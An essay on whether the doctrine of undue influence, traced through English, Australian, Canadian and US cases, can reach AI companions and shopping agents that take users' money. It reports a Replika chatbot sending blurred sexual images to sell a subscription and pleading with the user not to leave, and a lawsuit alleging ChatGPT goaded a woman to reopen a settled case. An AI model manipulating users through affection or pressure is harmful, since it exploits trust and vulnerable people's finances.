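# Undue influence as a test for AI agents that take money from users

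## How AI agents take money from users and what undue influence means

Undue influence is a doctrine in English law and the legal systems descended from it. It lets a court undo a gift or contract that resulted from one person's hold over another rather than from free choice. In a classic nineteenth-century case, an Oxford student sold his estate to his financial adviser for half its value, and the court undid the sale.

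AI agents now play a role similar to an adviser's. Here, an AI agent means an AI system that converses with a user and can recommend, arrange or make payments. It may talk to the same person every day, keep a record of what they confide, and then suggest that they buy something. The operator, the company that offers the agent and controls how it behaves, often profits when they do. Separate laws cover lies and threats. The harder case is a user who understood the price, was neither lied to nor threatened, and paid because they had come to trust or need the agent. The question is when that relationship makes the agent's financial suggestions illegitimate.

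### How the money moves

The most direct way AI agents take money from users is through companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to keep up a personal or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. The operator charges users for more of that relationship. Replika, which launched in 2017, offers around 100 messages, a short voice call and a few selfies for free. After that it costs $79.99 a year for the Plus plan or $89.99 for Max, according to *Replika AI Companion*, a third-party listing with US prices checked on December 3, 2026. Plus includes unlimited chat and "full memory", so subscribers are partly paying for a companion that remembers them.

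The companion can also do the selling. The legal scholar Claire Boine found that a Replika chatbot sent her blurred sexual images and then encouraged her to subscribe to see them. It also discouraged her from deleting the app, with messages such as "No you can't leave me." *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, treats both episodes as possible breaches of EU consumer law. They are one user's experience and predate the current product, but they show how a companion can use the same voice to express affection, sell a subscription and plead with the user to stay.

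Some in-app charges involve no sales pitch. In AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Candy AI Review 2026* (2026), the reviewer paid $9.99 for a month of the companion app Candy AI and received 100 tokens, which buy images, voice and video. The character then sent a photo and a 15-second video unasked, and the app deducted 26 tokens without confirmation because auto-sent media was on by default. The site earns referral fees from Candy AI and ranks it first, so its praise is worth little. Its complaint is a little more credible because it goes against the site's financial interest, though it rests on a single session. Such a charge is an odd fit for undue influence, since the user made no decision that could be influenced. The decision comes later, when the tokens run out and the user buys more.

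Shopping and finance assistants can earn money from businesses that want to sell to the user. ChatGPT has carried ads since February 9, 2026. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. It also says that it labels the ads and keeps them away from health and politics, and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI tells marketers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision" and "move closer to taking action". By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

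A labelled ad beside an answer is similar to an ad in a magazine. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announced a test of a newer format, Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This format is harder to classify because the ad can respond to the user, who reaches it through an assistant they already consult about other things.

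Commission ties the operator's income to the sale. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy from merchants without leaving the chat, and Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* reported that OpenAI had confirmed a 4% fee to merchants on the Shopify platform. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's assurance that product results were "organic and unsponsored" and that the fee did not affect them. But OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted by Mass Market Retailers, that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. The two statements are compatible, since the ranking could include use of Instant Checkout without including the fee it earned, but few shoppers would have drawn that distinction. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power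 Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, so the 4% fee is a past example of commission.

In personal finance, advice and offers can come from the same source. Intuit says its Credit Karma app in ChatGPT gives members credit coaching and personalized offers based on their financial profiles. PPC Land reported that on August 27, 2026, Experian launched a ChatGPT app that shows credit card offers from its partner lenders. Riley (2026), in *Experian Hooked Up With ChatGPT, So We Asked ChatGPT Why*, sees the launch as a sign that credit marketplaces are adapting their revenue models to AI. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on the duties of conversational agents, argues that conflicts of interest are likely when users do not know how an agent's incentives work. It compares this to the case of a doctor who recommends a drug trial and should tell the patient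 about any financial stake in it.

Some agents can also complete purchases by themselves. Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, has an Auto-Buy function that purchases a product once it hits a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Modern Retail tested the function under the assistant's earlier name in *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* and found that the fine print gave users 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. A companion feature, Buy for Me, handles the whole purchase at other retailers using the user's primary address and credit card, according to Chain Store Age. Purchases by agents are still limited. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that AI shopping had arrived but payments by agents had not, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping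 Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). In the same month, Sataua (2026) reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many consumers remained wary of giving bots the final say. Auto-Buy users choose the product and price beforehand, so any steering happens while they are deciding what they want.

In the remaining case, the money goes to fraudsters rather than to a legitimate operator. Romance and investment scams build trust over weeks of messages, and a chatbot can write those messages to many victims at once. Victims may think they are talking to a person, or may know they are talking to software but believe the service is honest. Scammers could also use advertising. OpenAI says it is building protections against scam ads, but a dishonest business that got past them could use a Sponsored Agent to reach people inside a product they trust. This is conjecture,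 as the format is still in testing. Scams nearly always involve a lie, so fraud law already covers the scammer. Undue influence matters more for third parties that are able to pay, such as the bank that sent the payment.

### What undue influence is, and what it is not

Undue influence is influence that leads a person to make a gift or contract that cannot fairly be treated as their free choice. A court that finds undue influence can set the transaction aside, so that the property or its value goes back. Until then the transaction stands, and a person who wants it set aside must generally return whatever they received under it.

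A hypothetical case helps distinguish undue influence from related doctrines. A retired man has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. One night its messages suggest he buy a lifetime plan for $2,000, and he does.

Suppose the messages had falsely claimed that the company would delete his companion at midnight unless he paid. That would be fraud, or at least misrepresentation, which in English law requires a false statement of fact that induces the contract (Holder and McDonald, 2026, *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*). If the messages had threatened to send his daughter what he had confided, his lawyer would plead duress. English duress law once covered only threats of violence, and judges developed undue influence partly to reach subtler pressure. If dementia had left him unable to understand what he was buying, the problem would be incapacity, which concerns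 the state of his mind and could arise even with an honest seller.

In another version of the case, he understood what $2,000 was, every message was true, and nobody threatened him. He paid because he had come to rely on the companion's judgement and could not bear to refuse it. Undue influence covers cases like this, where the defect lies in the relationship.

The line between undue influence and ordinary persuasion is much less clear. Every seller tries to influence buyers, and courts do not rescue people from their own folly, a principle stated in the English case *Allcard v Skinner*. If the man had seen the same offer on a banner on his first evening, it would have been advertising. Judges have disagreed about when influence becomes undue. Some require that the stronger party abused its influence. Others have thought it enough that the weaker party trusted the stronger one and that ordinary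 motives do not explain the transaction.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, argues that whether influence is acceptable depends partly on what people expect. Advertising in a market is mostly unobjectionable because everyone knows they are in one. It is less clear that this holds when an assistant acts as a friend or therapist, and the report adds that intimacy and emotional investment may widen the scope for unwarranted influence. This is a good reason to examine the relationship before judging the sales pitch, but it does not show that a person asking ChatGPT about hiking boots is in such a relationship. The report also suggests that the likelihood of successful influence could be enough to justify concern, whereas a claim of undue influence requires an actual gift or contract to undo.

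### Proving influence and presuming it

A person who wants to undo a payment can prove undue influence directly by showing that the other party had influence and used it, and that the payment resulted. They do not need to show that the deal was bad or even strange. Evidence is hard to get because pressure within families and between advisers and clients usually happens in private, and the person under pressure may not have recognised it.

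Courts therefore allow a second way to prove undue influence. If the claimant proves a relationship of trust and a suspicious transaction, the court infers undue influence unless the recipient shows that the payment was free. This inference is called the presumption of undue influence. The recipient can rebut it with evidence that the person paid after full, free and informed thought, usually by showing that they had independent advice from a qualified person with no stake in the transaction.

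AI agents change the balance between direct proof and the presumption, though it is not obvious in which direction. Direct proof should be easier because a conversation with a chatbot can leave a complete written record, which family disputes rarely do. But the operator is likely to hold much of that record, along with any tests of which messages sell best. The influence may also be spread across many messages. If a chatbot makes a mild suggestion after a year of warm, attentive replies, a lawyer can't point to a specific moment of pressure. The presumption is then probably the user's only practical route.

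Applied to an AI agent, the test comes down to four questions, in this order:

1. Did the user trust or depend on the agent? The law's term is a confidential relationship, in which one party relies on the other to look after their interests or is under the other's ascendancy. English courts assume influence in a few relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client. User and chatbot is not among them, so the user would have to prove it.
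2. Does the payment call for explanation? That is, is it too large or too odd for the ordinary motives of people in that relationship to explain? An $80 subscription almost certainly is not. A user's savings would be.
3. Has the party who gained answered the presumption with evidence that the user chose freely?
4. Whose influence was it? An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so, as Holder and McDonald set out, its contracts belong to whoever deploys it. With a Sponsored Agent or a scammer's chatbot, the user may have trusted one company and paid another.

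The second question already threatens to remove most of the business described above, which runs on small sums from a great many people.

### The state of the case law

No court appears to have applied the doctrine of undue influence to an AI agent yet. A search of web pages, news and preprints up to December 2026 found no such decision. The search was brief and did not cover court databases, so a minor or unreported ruling could exist.

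Plaintiffs have relied on other law. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) counted at least ten known lawsuits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes the companion service Character.AI. They involve six adults and four minors, seven of whom died by suicide, and the claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai, 2026) also describes plaintiffs using established negligence and product liability doctrines. A suit by the insurer Nippon Life is closer in its facts. It alleges that ChatGPT led a woman to breach a settlement by encouraging her to reopen her case. The insurer, not the woman who took the advice, is suing for tortious interference with contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded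 Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026).

Scholars, too, have mostly taken other approaches. *Regulating AI Companions*, The Regulatory Review's survey of recent legal scholarship, does not include undue influence. The closest approach it covers is Clare Huntington's argument from family law, which already intervenes in relationships to correct imbalances of power.

Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, told Psychiatric Times that plaintiffs may try to claim undue influence by chatbots. He doubts that this will go well, because the influencer must benefit from the victim's decision and it is hard to see what a chatbot gains. That is a serious obstacle in cases about a suicide or a psychotic episode, at least where courts require a benefit, which English courts do not clearly do. It is a much weaker objection when a user buys a subscription at an AI companion's suggestion, because the operator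 receives the money.

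## How English courts presume undue influence

The modern version of the presumption comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which covered eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had used undue influence to get her signature. The judges had to settle what a bank should do before relying on such a signature, but first they had to explain how a court can find undue influence within a marriage, where there are rarely witnesses. Lord Nicholls gave the explanation, and the other four judges supported it.

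He relied on a question that Lord Eldon asked in *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a case about a widow's gift to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon was willing to assume that she had intended the gift, but he asked how that intention was produced. In the example of the retired man who bought a $2,000 lifetime plan from his companion chatbot, the operator could not win simply by proving that the man knew the price and wanted the plan.

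Lord Nicholls described two kinds of improper influence. The first is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The second arises when one person has gained such a hold over another that the weaker person tends to agree to whatever the stronger one proposes. The stronger person can then take unfair advantage without any particular act of persuasion. The presumption exists mainly to deal with the second kind.

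### Proving two facts to shift the burden

According to Lord Nicholls, the claimant must prove two things. The first is that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had ascendancy over them. The second is that the transaction calls for explanation because the relationship does not readily account for it. If the claimant proves both, the other party must produce evidence to counter the inference that they abused the relationship.

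Lord Nicholls illustrated this with *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), in which an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to use their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children were not fully free of their father's control and seemed to know nothing about business. He therefore expected the father to explain the transaction. The father did not come to court, and the children won.

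A court that presumes undue influence is drawing an inference from the evidence, not applying a mechanical rule. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls compared the presumption to a rule in negligence law that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that does not normally happen without it. The claimant still has the overall burden of proof, and the judge decides on all the evidence at the end of the trial. Lord Clyde disliked the usual division into "actual" and "presumed" undue influence because it confuses what undue influence is with how a claimant proves it.

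Lord Nicholls refused to give a complete list of relationships that count, because they are "infinitely various". He thought trust, reliance, dependence, vulnerability and domination each described only some of the cases. Even a commercial relationship can qualify. A bank's customers do not normally trust it in the required sense, but CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence*, an Australian textbook chapter, gives *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975) as an exception. In that case, a man guaranteed his son's debts to a bank he had long dealt with. The bank did not tell him about the son's financial difficulties, and it failed to rebut the presumption.

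That example helps a user suing an AI company, but two remarks in *Etridge* could hurt the claim. Lord Nicholls first stated the presumption with reference to trust in the management of the claimant's financial affairs, though he put it more broadly a few paragraphs later, without mentioning money. Lord Hobhouse pointed out that trust is divisible, because a wife may leave some decisions to her husband and keep others for herself. The operator of a companion chatbot could argue that a user trusted the chatbot for comfort but never for advice on spending.

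Because the transaction must call for explanation, the presumption does not cover ordinary gifts and payments. Without this requirement, Lord Nicholls said, a court would have to presume undue influence when a child gave a parent a Christmas present or a patient agreed to pay a doctor's reasonable fees. He took the test from Lord Justice Lindley's judgment in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). The recipient has to justify a gift if it is too large to account for "on the ground of friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives". For a small gift, the claimant needs some proof that the recipient used their influence, not just that they had it.

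Before *Etridge*, courts asked instead whether the transaction was to the claimant's "manifest disadvantage". That test worked for large gifts and for sales at a low price, but judges could not agree on how to apply it to a wife who guaranteed her husband's business debts. She received nothing for the guarantee, yet she might live on what the business earned. Lord Nicholls dropped the phrase and returned to Lindley's wording. Ho (2002), in *Undue Influence*, argues that this solved little, because a judge still has to compare the claimant's loss with the nature of the relationship. "Calls for explanation" only restates the conclusion of that comparison, Ho argues, whereas "manifest disadvantage" at least named the thing to look for. This seems right, since a judge applying Lindley's test must compare the payment with ordinary motives but has no figure or proportion at which a payment becomes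 suspicious.

Lord Nicholls did add one piece of guidance. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the stronger the recipient's explanation has to be.

### Relationships in which courts always presume influence

In some relationships the claimant does not have to prove trust. Lord Nicholls's examples were parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. A client who gives a house to her solicitor need only show that he was her solicitor. The court will then presume that he had influence over her, and he cannot rebut this by showing that she was strong-willed and ignored most of his advice.

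The recipient can still keep the house. Lord Nicholls called the presumption in these relationships irrebuttable, but Ho points out that this wording is confusing, because the recipient can dispute that he used his influence improperly, though not that he had it. The client must also show that the transaction calls for explanation, which is why solicitors can charge for their work without having to prove each time that the client was free to refuse.

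Allen (2022) adds religious advisers and their followers to the list, citing *Allcard v Skinner*. The categories are less rigid in practice than they sound. Ho describes a Singapore case, *Rajabali Jumabhoy v Ameerali R Jumabhoy*, in which the judge refused to apply the presumption between an elderly father and adult sons who had run their own lives for decades.

Husband and wife are not on the list, although judges have long known that a husband may have great influence over his wife and may use it unfairly. Courts reserve the list for relationships in which they would not normally expect large gifts from the vulnerable person, and a wife giving her husband a large sum out of affection is not strange. A wife can still prove that she trusted her husband with their finances and that he put his own interests first. Even then, a guarantee of his business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation,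 because a couple's fortunes usually rise and fall together and wives often have good reasons to sign.

English courts do not presume influence merely because a person is old. *The elderly and undue influence inter vivos* (2003) describes a nineteenth-century doctrine that gave older people no special legal status, although courts increasingly recognise that older people may need the doctrine's protection. An older claimant, like any other, usually has to prove that they trusted a particular person.

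Lord Nicholls's reasons for having a list partly fit companion chatbots, since people do not normally expect a user to give a chatbot's operator a large gift. But in the listed relationships one party is typically vulnerable and dependent, while many people use chatbots for ordinary tasks such as planning dinner. A court is therefore unlikely to add chatbots and their users to the list as a class.

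### Gifts without wrongdoing in *Allcard v Skinner*

Miss Allcard was the daughter of a wealthy merchant. In 1868 her priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood that worked for the poor in London, and she joined it in 1870. She took vows of poverty and obedience. Allen recounts that from 1871 Miss Allcard gave the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner, large sums of money and railway stock inherited from her father. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to take outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. Miss Allcard left in 1879, became a Catholic, and in 1885 sued to recover gifts worth £10,171.

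She lost at trial. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent, knew exactly what she had done, and had kept signing cheques for years to carry it out. Mr Justice Kekewich gave most weight to her state of mind when she first decided to join and to advice from her brother, a barrister.

Judges Cotton, Lindley and Bowen heard Miss Allcard's case, *Allcard v. Skinner*, in the Court of Appeal. By then she was claiming only the railway stock she had given in 1874. They considered her position when she made those gifts, after several years under the rule of obedience. Miss Skinner had behaved well in most respects. Lindley found no evidence that anyone had pressed Miss Allcard to join or to give, and Miss Skinner had not kept the money for herself. He admitted that it was "going a long way" to let Miss Allcard rely on undue influence when her own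 devotion had led her to make the gifts.

In Allcard v Skinner, Lindley thought that Miss Allcard had given under a pressure she could not resist while it lasted. He thought the pressure came from her training, her vows and the rules of the sisterhood. Someone independent could have told her that the vows had no legal force and that she would not get her property back if she left. Because nobody had, there was no way to know what she would have done with that advice. The presumption of undue influence applied, and Miss Skinner could not rebut it.

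The judges based the presumption on public policy rather than on any wrong by Miss Skinner. Cotton said that the court intervenes to prevent people from abusing relationships of influence. Lindley reasoned that a person with influence may be able to use it in circumstances that make proof impossible, so courts require proof that the person did not use it. Bowen said the rule left Miss Allcard free to dispose of her property as she liked and placed "a fetter" on the conscience of the recipient.

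Miss Allcard still did not recover the stock, because she had waited too long. Her solicitor had told her in 1880 that the sum was too large to leave without asking for it back, but she had preferred not to pursue it. According to a Papers Past newspaper report of the trial, she seems to have sued only after another former sister recovered her own property. A user who stops talking to a companion chatbot and complains about the payments six years later could face the same difficulty.

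Allen mainly criticizes how later courts have used Allcard v Skinner. He argues that they apply the presumption to religious gifts in a general way, with little attention to the believer's faith or original decision to join, which had at least troubled the judges in 1887. A person may give a great deal to a church because they believe in it, and the church's influence is part of what they sought. The same objection applies to companion chatbots, because some users pay for one in order to have a close relationship with it, and a court that treated all closeness as suspect would ignore that choice. Lindley's answer was that Miss Allcard's enthusiasm explained her gifts but did not show that she was independent when she made them.

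### An honest recipient in *Hammond v Osborn*

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal applied these principles to a neighbour. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in Essex, was 72, had never married and had trouble walking. Around Easter 1998, Susan Osborn, who lived down the road, found him holding on to railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began to do his shopping and have tea with him. That July she found him collapsed under his kitchen table, two days after a fall. When he came out of hospital in October, she agreed to provide two meals a day, and he authorised her to draw on his current account to pay bills.

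Mr Pritler then told her he had some savings and would like her to have them. She said nothing. He raised the idea twice more over the following months, and each time she politely let it drop. On September 7, 1999, he fell again and went back into hospital. She told the care coordinator she was concerned about his memory. That evening he told her where to find the papers for his investments and asked her to cash them all in and keep the money.

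This time she agreed. Her son Lee Francis, a former bank branch manager, went through the papers with her, and they cashed in the investments together. In October she wrote four cheques transferring £297,005 from Mr Pritler's account to hers. He signed the first three.

The gift came to about 91.6% of his liquid assets. It left him with roughly £27,000 in cash, a house worth about £130,000 and a net income of about £14,000 a year, mostly from his pension. Selling the investments also made him liable for £49,670.92 in tax. If he had lived to pay it, he would have used up all his cash and still owed more than £22,000. Mrs Osborn had asked him whether he was sure, but had not told him how much the investments were worth or what share of his savings they were, and had not discussed the tax.

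He died that November without a will. His cousin Margaret Hammond, who administered the estate, sued to recover the money. Her suspicions were reasonable, since Mrs Osborn had twice falsely told the estate's solicitor that she held no papers relating to it. Mrs Hammond argued that he had transferred the money only so that Mrs Osborn could manage it for him or, alternatively, that Mrs Osborn had obtained it by undue influence.

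The trial judge, Mr Justice Mackay, rejected both arguments. He accepted that Mrs Osborn had lied after the death because her husband had ordered her to keep quiet, and he found her an essentially truthful witness with a genuine affection for Mr Pritler. He found that the gift was entirely Mr Pritler's idea and that Mr Pritler had thought about it for nearly a year. Mr Pritler knew she was unhappy in her marriage and wanted to help her set up on her own. The judge also found that Mr Pritler was somewhat confused by then but still understood what he was doing.

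The Court of Appeal accepted that Mr Pritler had meant to make a gift and still set it aside. Mrs Osborn's side had conceded that he trusted her and that the gift was large enough to raise the presumption, so the only question was whether she had rebutted it. She had to show that he gave the money after "full, free and informed thought", and Sir Martin Nourse held that she could not. Mr Pritler knew that he was giving away something substantial, but nobody had told him even roughly how much it was, or asked whether he could live on what remained. He had received no advice from anyone, and Mr Francis said in evidence that he himself had been "acting for my mum".

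Lord Justice Ward agreed, with a slightly different emphasis. The trial judge had relied heavily on the fact that Mr Pritler understood what he was doing, and Ward thought this missed the point. He adopted a line from a leading textbook on equity: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." Mr Pritler's long-held wish to make the gift did not help Mrs Osborn much, because he had formed it while he depended on her. Gratitude did not explain the gift either, since it was "wholly out of proportion" to her kindness. Ward added that a modest gift to thank her would have been a different matter.

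On appeal, her lawyer mainly argued that a recipient rebuts the presumption by showing that she did nothing sinister. Nourse rejected this argument, citing *Allcard*. He thought her conduct was open to criticism, given the lies to the solicitor, but said that even if it hadn't been, public policy required positive proof that nobody had abused Mr Pritler's trust. Ward was willing to accept that she had done nothing reprehensible, and he still would have made her return the money.

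The decision does not fit easily with *Etridge*. Lord Nicholls had said that the presumption only requires the recipient to produce evidence, after which the judge weighs everything and the claimant still has the burden of proof. Mrs Osborn did produce evidence, and the trial judge believed most of it, yet the Court of Appeal treated her as having to prove that the donor chose freely. Lord Nicholls had also said that undue influence means that someone has misused their influence. Nourse answered that a court presumes misuse until the recipient disproves it. This makes the two judgments formally consistent, but it allows a court to presume misuse by someone the trial judge had cleared of betraying anyone's trust. The conflict reflects an unresolved dispute over whether the doctrine punishes exploitation or protects consent.

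The result is also uncomfortable because a rule meant to protect Mr Pritler benefited cousins to whom he had shown no wish to leave anything. He never asked for his money back, and the judge found that his ties to his blood relations were very weak. Ward said that the court would readily have helped him if he had lived and changed his mind, which is probably true, but he might not have changed it.

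*Hammond* is probably the most useful English case for a user who wants to recover a large payment to an AI company. On its reasoning, if the user had trusted the agent and nobody had made clear to them what the payment would do to their finances, the company could not defeat the claim just by proving that the agent never asked for the money, that every message was true and that no employee meant any harm. The case helps much less with the payments that operators mostly receive. Mr Pritler gave away nearly all his savings and received nothing under the transaction, whereas a subscriber to a companion app spends a small sum and gets a service.

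### Where Australian and Canadian law differs

The leading Australian case is the High Court's *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936). John Buttress was a 67-year-old widower who could not read or write and relied on others in business matters. Four months after his wife died, he transferred a cottage to her relative Mary Johnson, who had been kind to the couple. He lived on the rent from that cottage. Mrs Johnson's solicitor's office prepared the transfer, and Mr Buttress had no independent advice. The court set the transfer aside. Chief Justice Latham said that Mrs Johnson's burden was especially heavy because Mr Buttress had given her practically everything he owned. Lord Nicholls later took a similar approach, requiring a stronger explanation for a greater disadvantage.

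Latham stated the presumption more broadly than English judges do. He said it arises wherever trust puts the recipient in a position to exercise dominion over the giver, and he did not separately require a transaction that calls for explanation. Later writers disagree about whether Australian law requires such a transaction. Allen says it does, citing the High Court's decision in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), which concerned a prenuptial agreement. The CAUL OER Collective chapter calls the position somewhat unclear, because one Australian court followed the English requirement and a judge in another case doubted it but did not need to decide the point.

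In Canada, Justice Bertha Wilson proposed a compromise in *Geffen v Goodman Estate* (1991). She thought a relationship with the potential for domination was enough to raise the presumption for a gift, but that a claimant challenging a commercial bargain must also show that it unduly disadvantaged them or unduly benefited the other party.

The difference matters most for small payments such as an $80 subscription, which would rarely raise the presumption in England. If trust alone were enough in Australia, the operator would have to justify the sale. Wilson's approach would probably lead to the English result, since a subscription at the normal price is a commercial bargain and hard to call unfair. But if a user donated to the company because their companion said it needed help, Wilson would not have required the user to show that the amount was suspicious.

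## How American courts and adult protective services weigh the signs

American courts also presume undue influence, usually in disputes over wills, but unlike English courts, they tend to require that the person who gained helped bring about the transfer. In California, a challenger raises the presumption by showing that this person had a confidential relationship with the will-maker, took an active part in getting the document prepared or signed, and would benefit unduly from it. The legal research company Alexi quotes this rule from *Miranda v. Alford* (2019). A California statute also lists factors for judging undue influence, and the state's social workers use a checklist based on them.

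### Active procurement in *Carpenter*

Coketine Carpenter, a 52-year-old Florida widow, signed a will in the hospital on September 1, 1966, four days before she died. It left everything to her daughter Mary and nothing to her three sons, although Mrs. Carpenter had often said she would divide her estate equally. Mary had called her own lawyer on August 30 with instructions for the will, and she called again the next day to say it was urgent. The lawyer drove to the hospital, questioned Mrs. Carpenter without Mary in the room, and then read her the will in front of two witnesses, one of them a doctor.

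Two of the sons contested the will, and the dispute reached the Florida Supreme Court. McCain (1971) held in *In re Estate of Carpenter* that the presumption of undue influence arises when a substantial beneficiary has a confidential relationship with the will-maker and is active in procuring the will. The relationship was easy to prove because it can be "moral, social, domestic, or merely personal", and Mary herself testified that her mother depended on her heavily.

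For active procurement, McCain drew seven signs from earlier cases:

- The beneficiary is there when the will-maker signs.
- The beneficiary is there when the will-maker says they want a will.
- The beneficiary recommends the lawyer.
- The beneficiary knows what the will contains before the will-maker signs it.
- The beneficiary gives the lawyer instructions.
- The beneficiary finds the witnesses.
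- The beneficiary keeps the will afterwards.

McCain did not expect challengers to prove all seven, and thought later cases would add others. At least four were present in Mary's case. Dean Mead, a Florida law firm, lists three more that Florida courts recognise: isolating the will-maker and disparaging the family, mental inequality between the two people, and an unreasonable will.

McCain then made the presumption much weaker. Mary only had to give a reasonable explanation for her role, and once she did, the presumption vanished. The trial judge could still weigh the facts behind it as evidence. McCain's reason was that undue influence is often as hard to disprove as to prove, so a beneficiary who had to disprove it would nearly always lose.

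Florida's legislature rejected that approach in 2002. The beneficiary must now prove there was no undue influence, because the presumption serves a public policy against the abuse of trust. *Florida's New Statutory Presumption of Undue Influence*, a Florida Bar Journal article, argues that the rule should also apply to lifetime gifts, although the legislature put it in a statute about wills. English judges disagree in the same way. McCain's version is close to what Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge*, while the 2002 statute is closer to how the Court of Appeal treated Mrs Osborn in *Hammond*.

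Active procurement would filter out far fewer cases against AI agents, because every company arranges its own sales, while it is unusual for a daughter to arrange her mother's will. An agent that recommends a plan, states the price and fills in the payment form has plainly helped to procure the purchase, but so has an airline's booking page. A court would have to rely on the other two requirements, the confidential relationship and the undue benefit.

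### Gifts to paid carers in California

For some relationships, California does not require the challenger to prove trust or procurement. Its legislature passed a law in 1993 after reports that a lawyer had drafted many older people's wills and trusts and made himself a major or sole beneficiary. In 1997 it extended the law to carers, who often work alone with the person they look after.

Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21380*, the current rule, requires a court to presume that fraud or undue influence produced a gift to a dependent adult's "care custodian" if the adult signed the will, trust or other document while receiving the carer's services, or within 90 days before or after. The carer can rebut this only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one. A carer who fails must pay all the costs of the case, including reasonable lawyers' fees. Someone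 who drafted the document in their own favour generally cannot rebut the presumption.

The definition of a dependent adult limits the rule considerably. According to the California Law Revision Commission's *Terminology Relating to Persons with Disabilities* (2026), a person aged 65 or over qualifies if they cannot properly provide for their own physical needs, or if mental deficits make it difficult for them to manage money or resist fraud or undue influence. For younger adults, the difficulty in managing money or resisting fraud or undue influence must be "substantial".

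Under Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21382*, the presumption does not apply to gifts to relatives, cohabitants, charities or public bodies, or to gifts of $5,000 or less from estates above a certain size. Under Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21384*, it also does not apply if an independent lawyer counsels the giver with no beneficiary present and certifies that the gift is not the product of fraud or undue influence.

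Unpaid friends are also exempt if the friendship began at least 90 days before the care, at least six months before the death, and before any admission to hospice. The legislature added this exception in 2010, after the state's Supreme Court had held that the earlier law covered friends as well as professionals. The California Court of Appeal considered the exception in *Robinson v. Gutierrez* (2023). Elvira Gutierrez moved in with Gwyneth Robinson in 2015 and did her cleaning, laundry and driving in return for free room and board. In October 2018, ten days before she died, Ms Robinson left Ms Gutierrez her whole estate. The trial judge treated Ms Gutierrez as an unpaid friend and found no undue influence. The appeal court held that room and board was pay, which made her a care custodian, so the trial judge had to decide the case again with the burden of proof on Ms Gutierrez.

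This statute almost certainly does not apply to companion chatbots, because it covers gifts made in documents such as wills, and a subscription is a purchase. It is still relevant because the legislature used payment as an objective way to tell a friend from someone who might be after the money. However friendly its chatbot is, an operator that charges for companionship would fall in the second group.

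### The four factors in section 15610.70

Until 2014, California's main definition of undue influence dated from 1872. *Undue Influence: Definitions and Applications* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010), a study for the San Francisco probate court, found that no American state had a clear definition in its probate code. The old law had developed around completed transactions, but judges increasingly had to decide whether someone was currently under undue influence and needed a conservator, a person whom a court appoints to manage another's affairs.

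The new definition, in section 15610.70 of FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, describes undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will, causes them to act or refrain from acting, and "results in inequity". A judge must consider four factors. The first two columns below summarise the statute, and the third assesses what a record of conversations with an AI agent could add.

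| Factor | Evidence the statute lists | What a conversation log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Age, illness, injury, disability, incapacity, impaired cognition, education, distress, isolation or dependency; whether the influencer knew or should have known | What the user disclosed about their health, mood or loneliness, and when |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Status as a fiduciary, relative, carer, health or legal professional, spiritual adviser or expert | How the agent described itself, and whether the user deferred to it |
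| Actions or tactics | Control over medication, sleep, information or contact with others; affection, intimidation or coercion; starting changes to property rights; haste, secrecy, odd times and places; claims of expertise | Nearly all of this except control over physical needs |
| Equity of the result | Economic effect on the victim; departure from earlier intentions or habits; value given against value received; fit with the length and nature of the relationship | The price and the product, but rarely the user's savings |

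Under the statute, an inequitable result is also not enough by itself to prove undue influence. Suppose the retired man had paid $2,000 for his companion's lifetime plan without any suggestion from the chatbot. At Replika's price of $79.99 a year for Plus, $2,000 would buy about 25 years of service, which is a poor deal for someone in his late seventies. He would still need evidence about his vulnerability, the chatbot's authority or its tactics.

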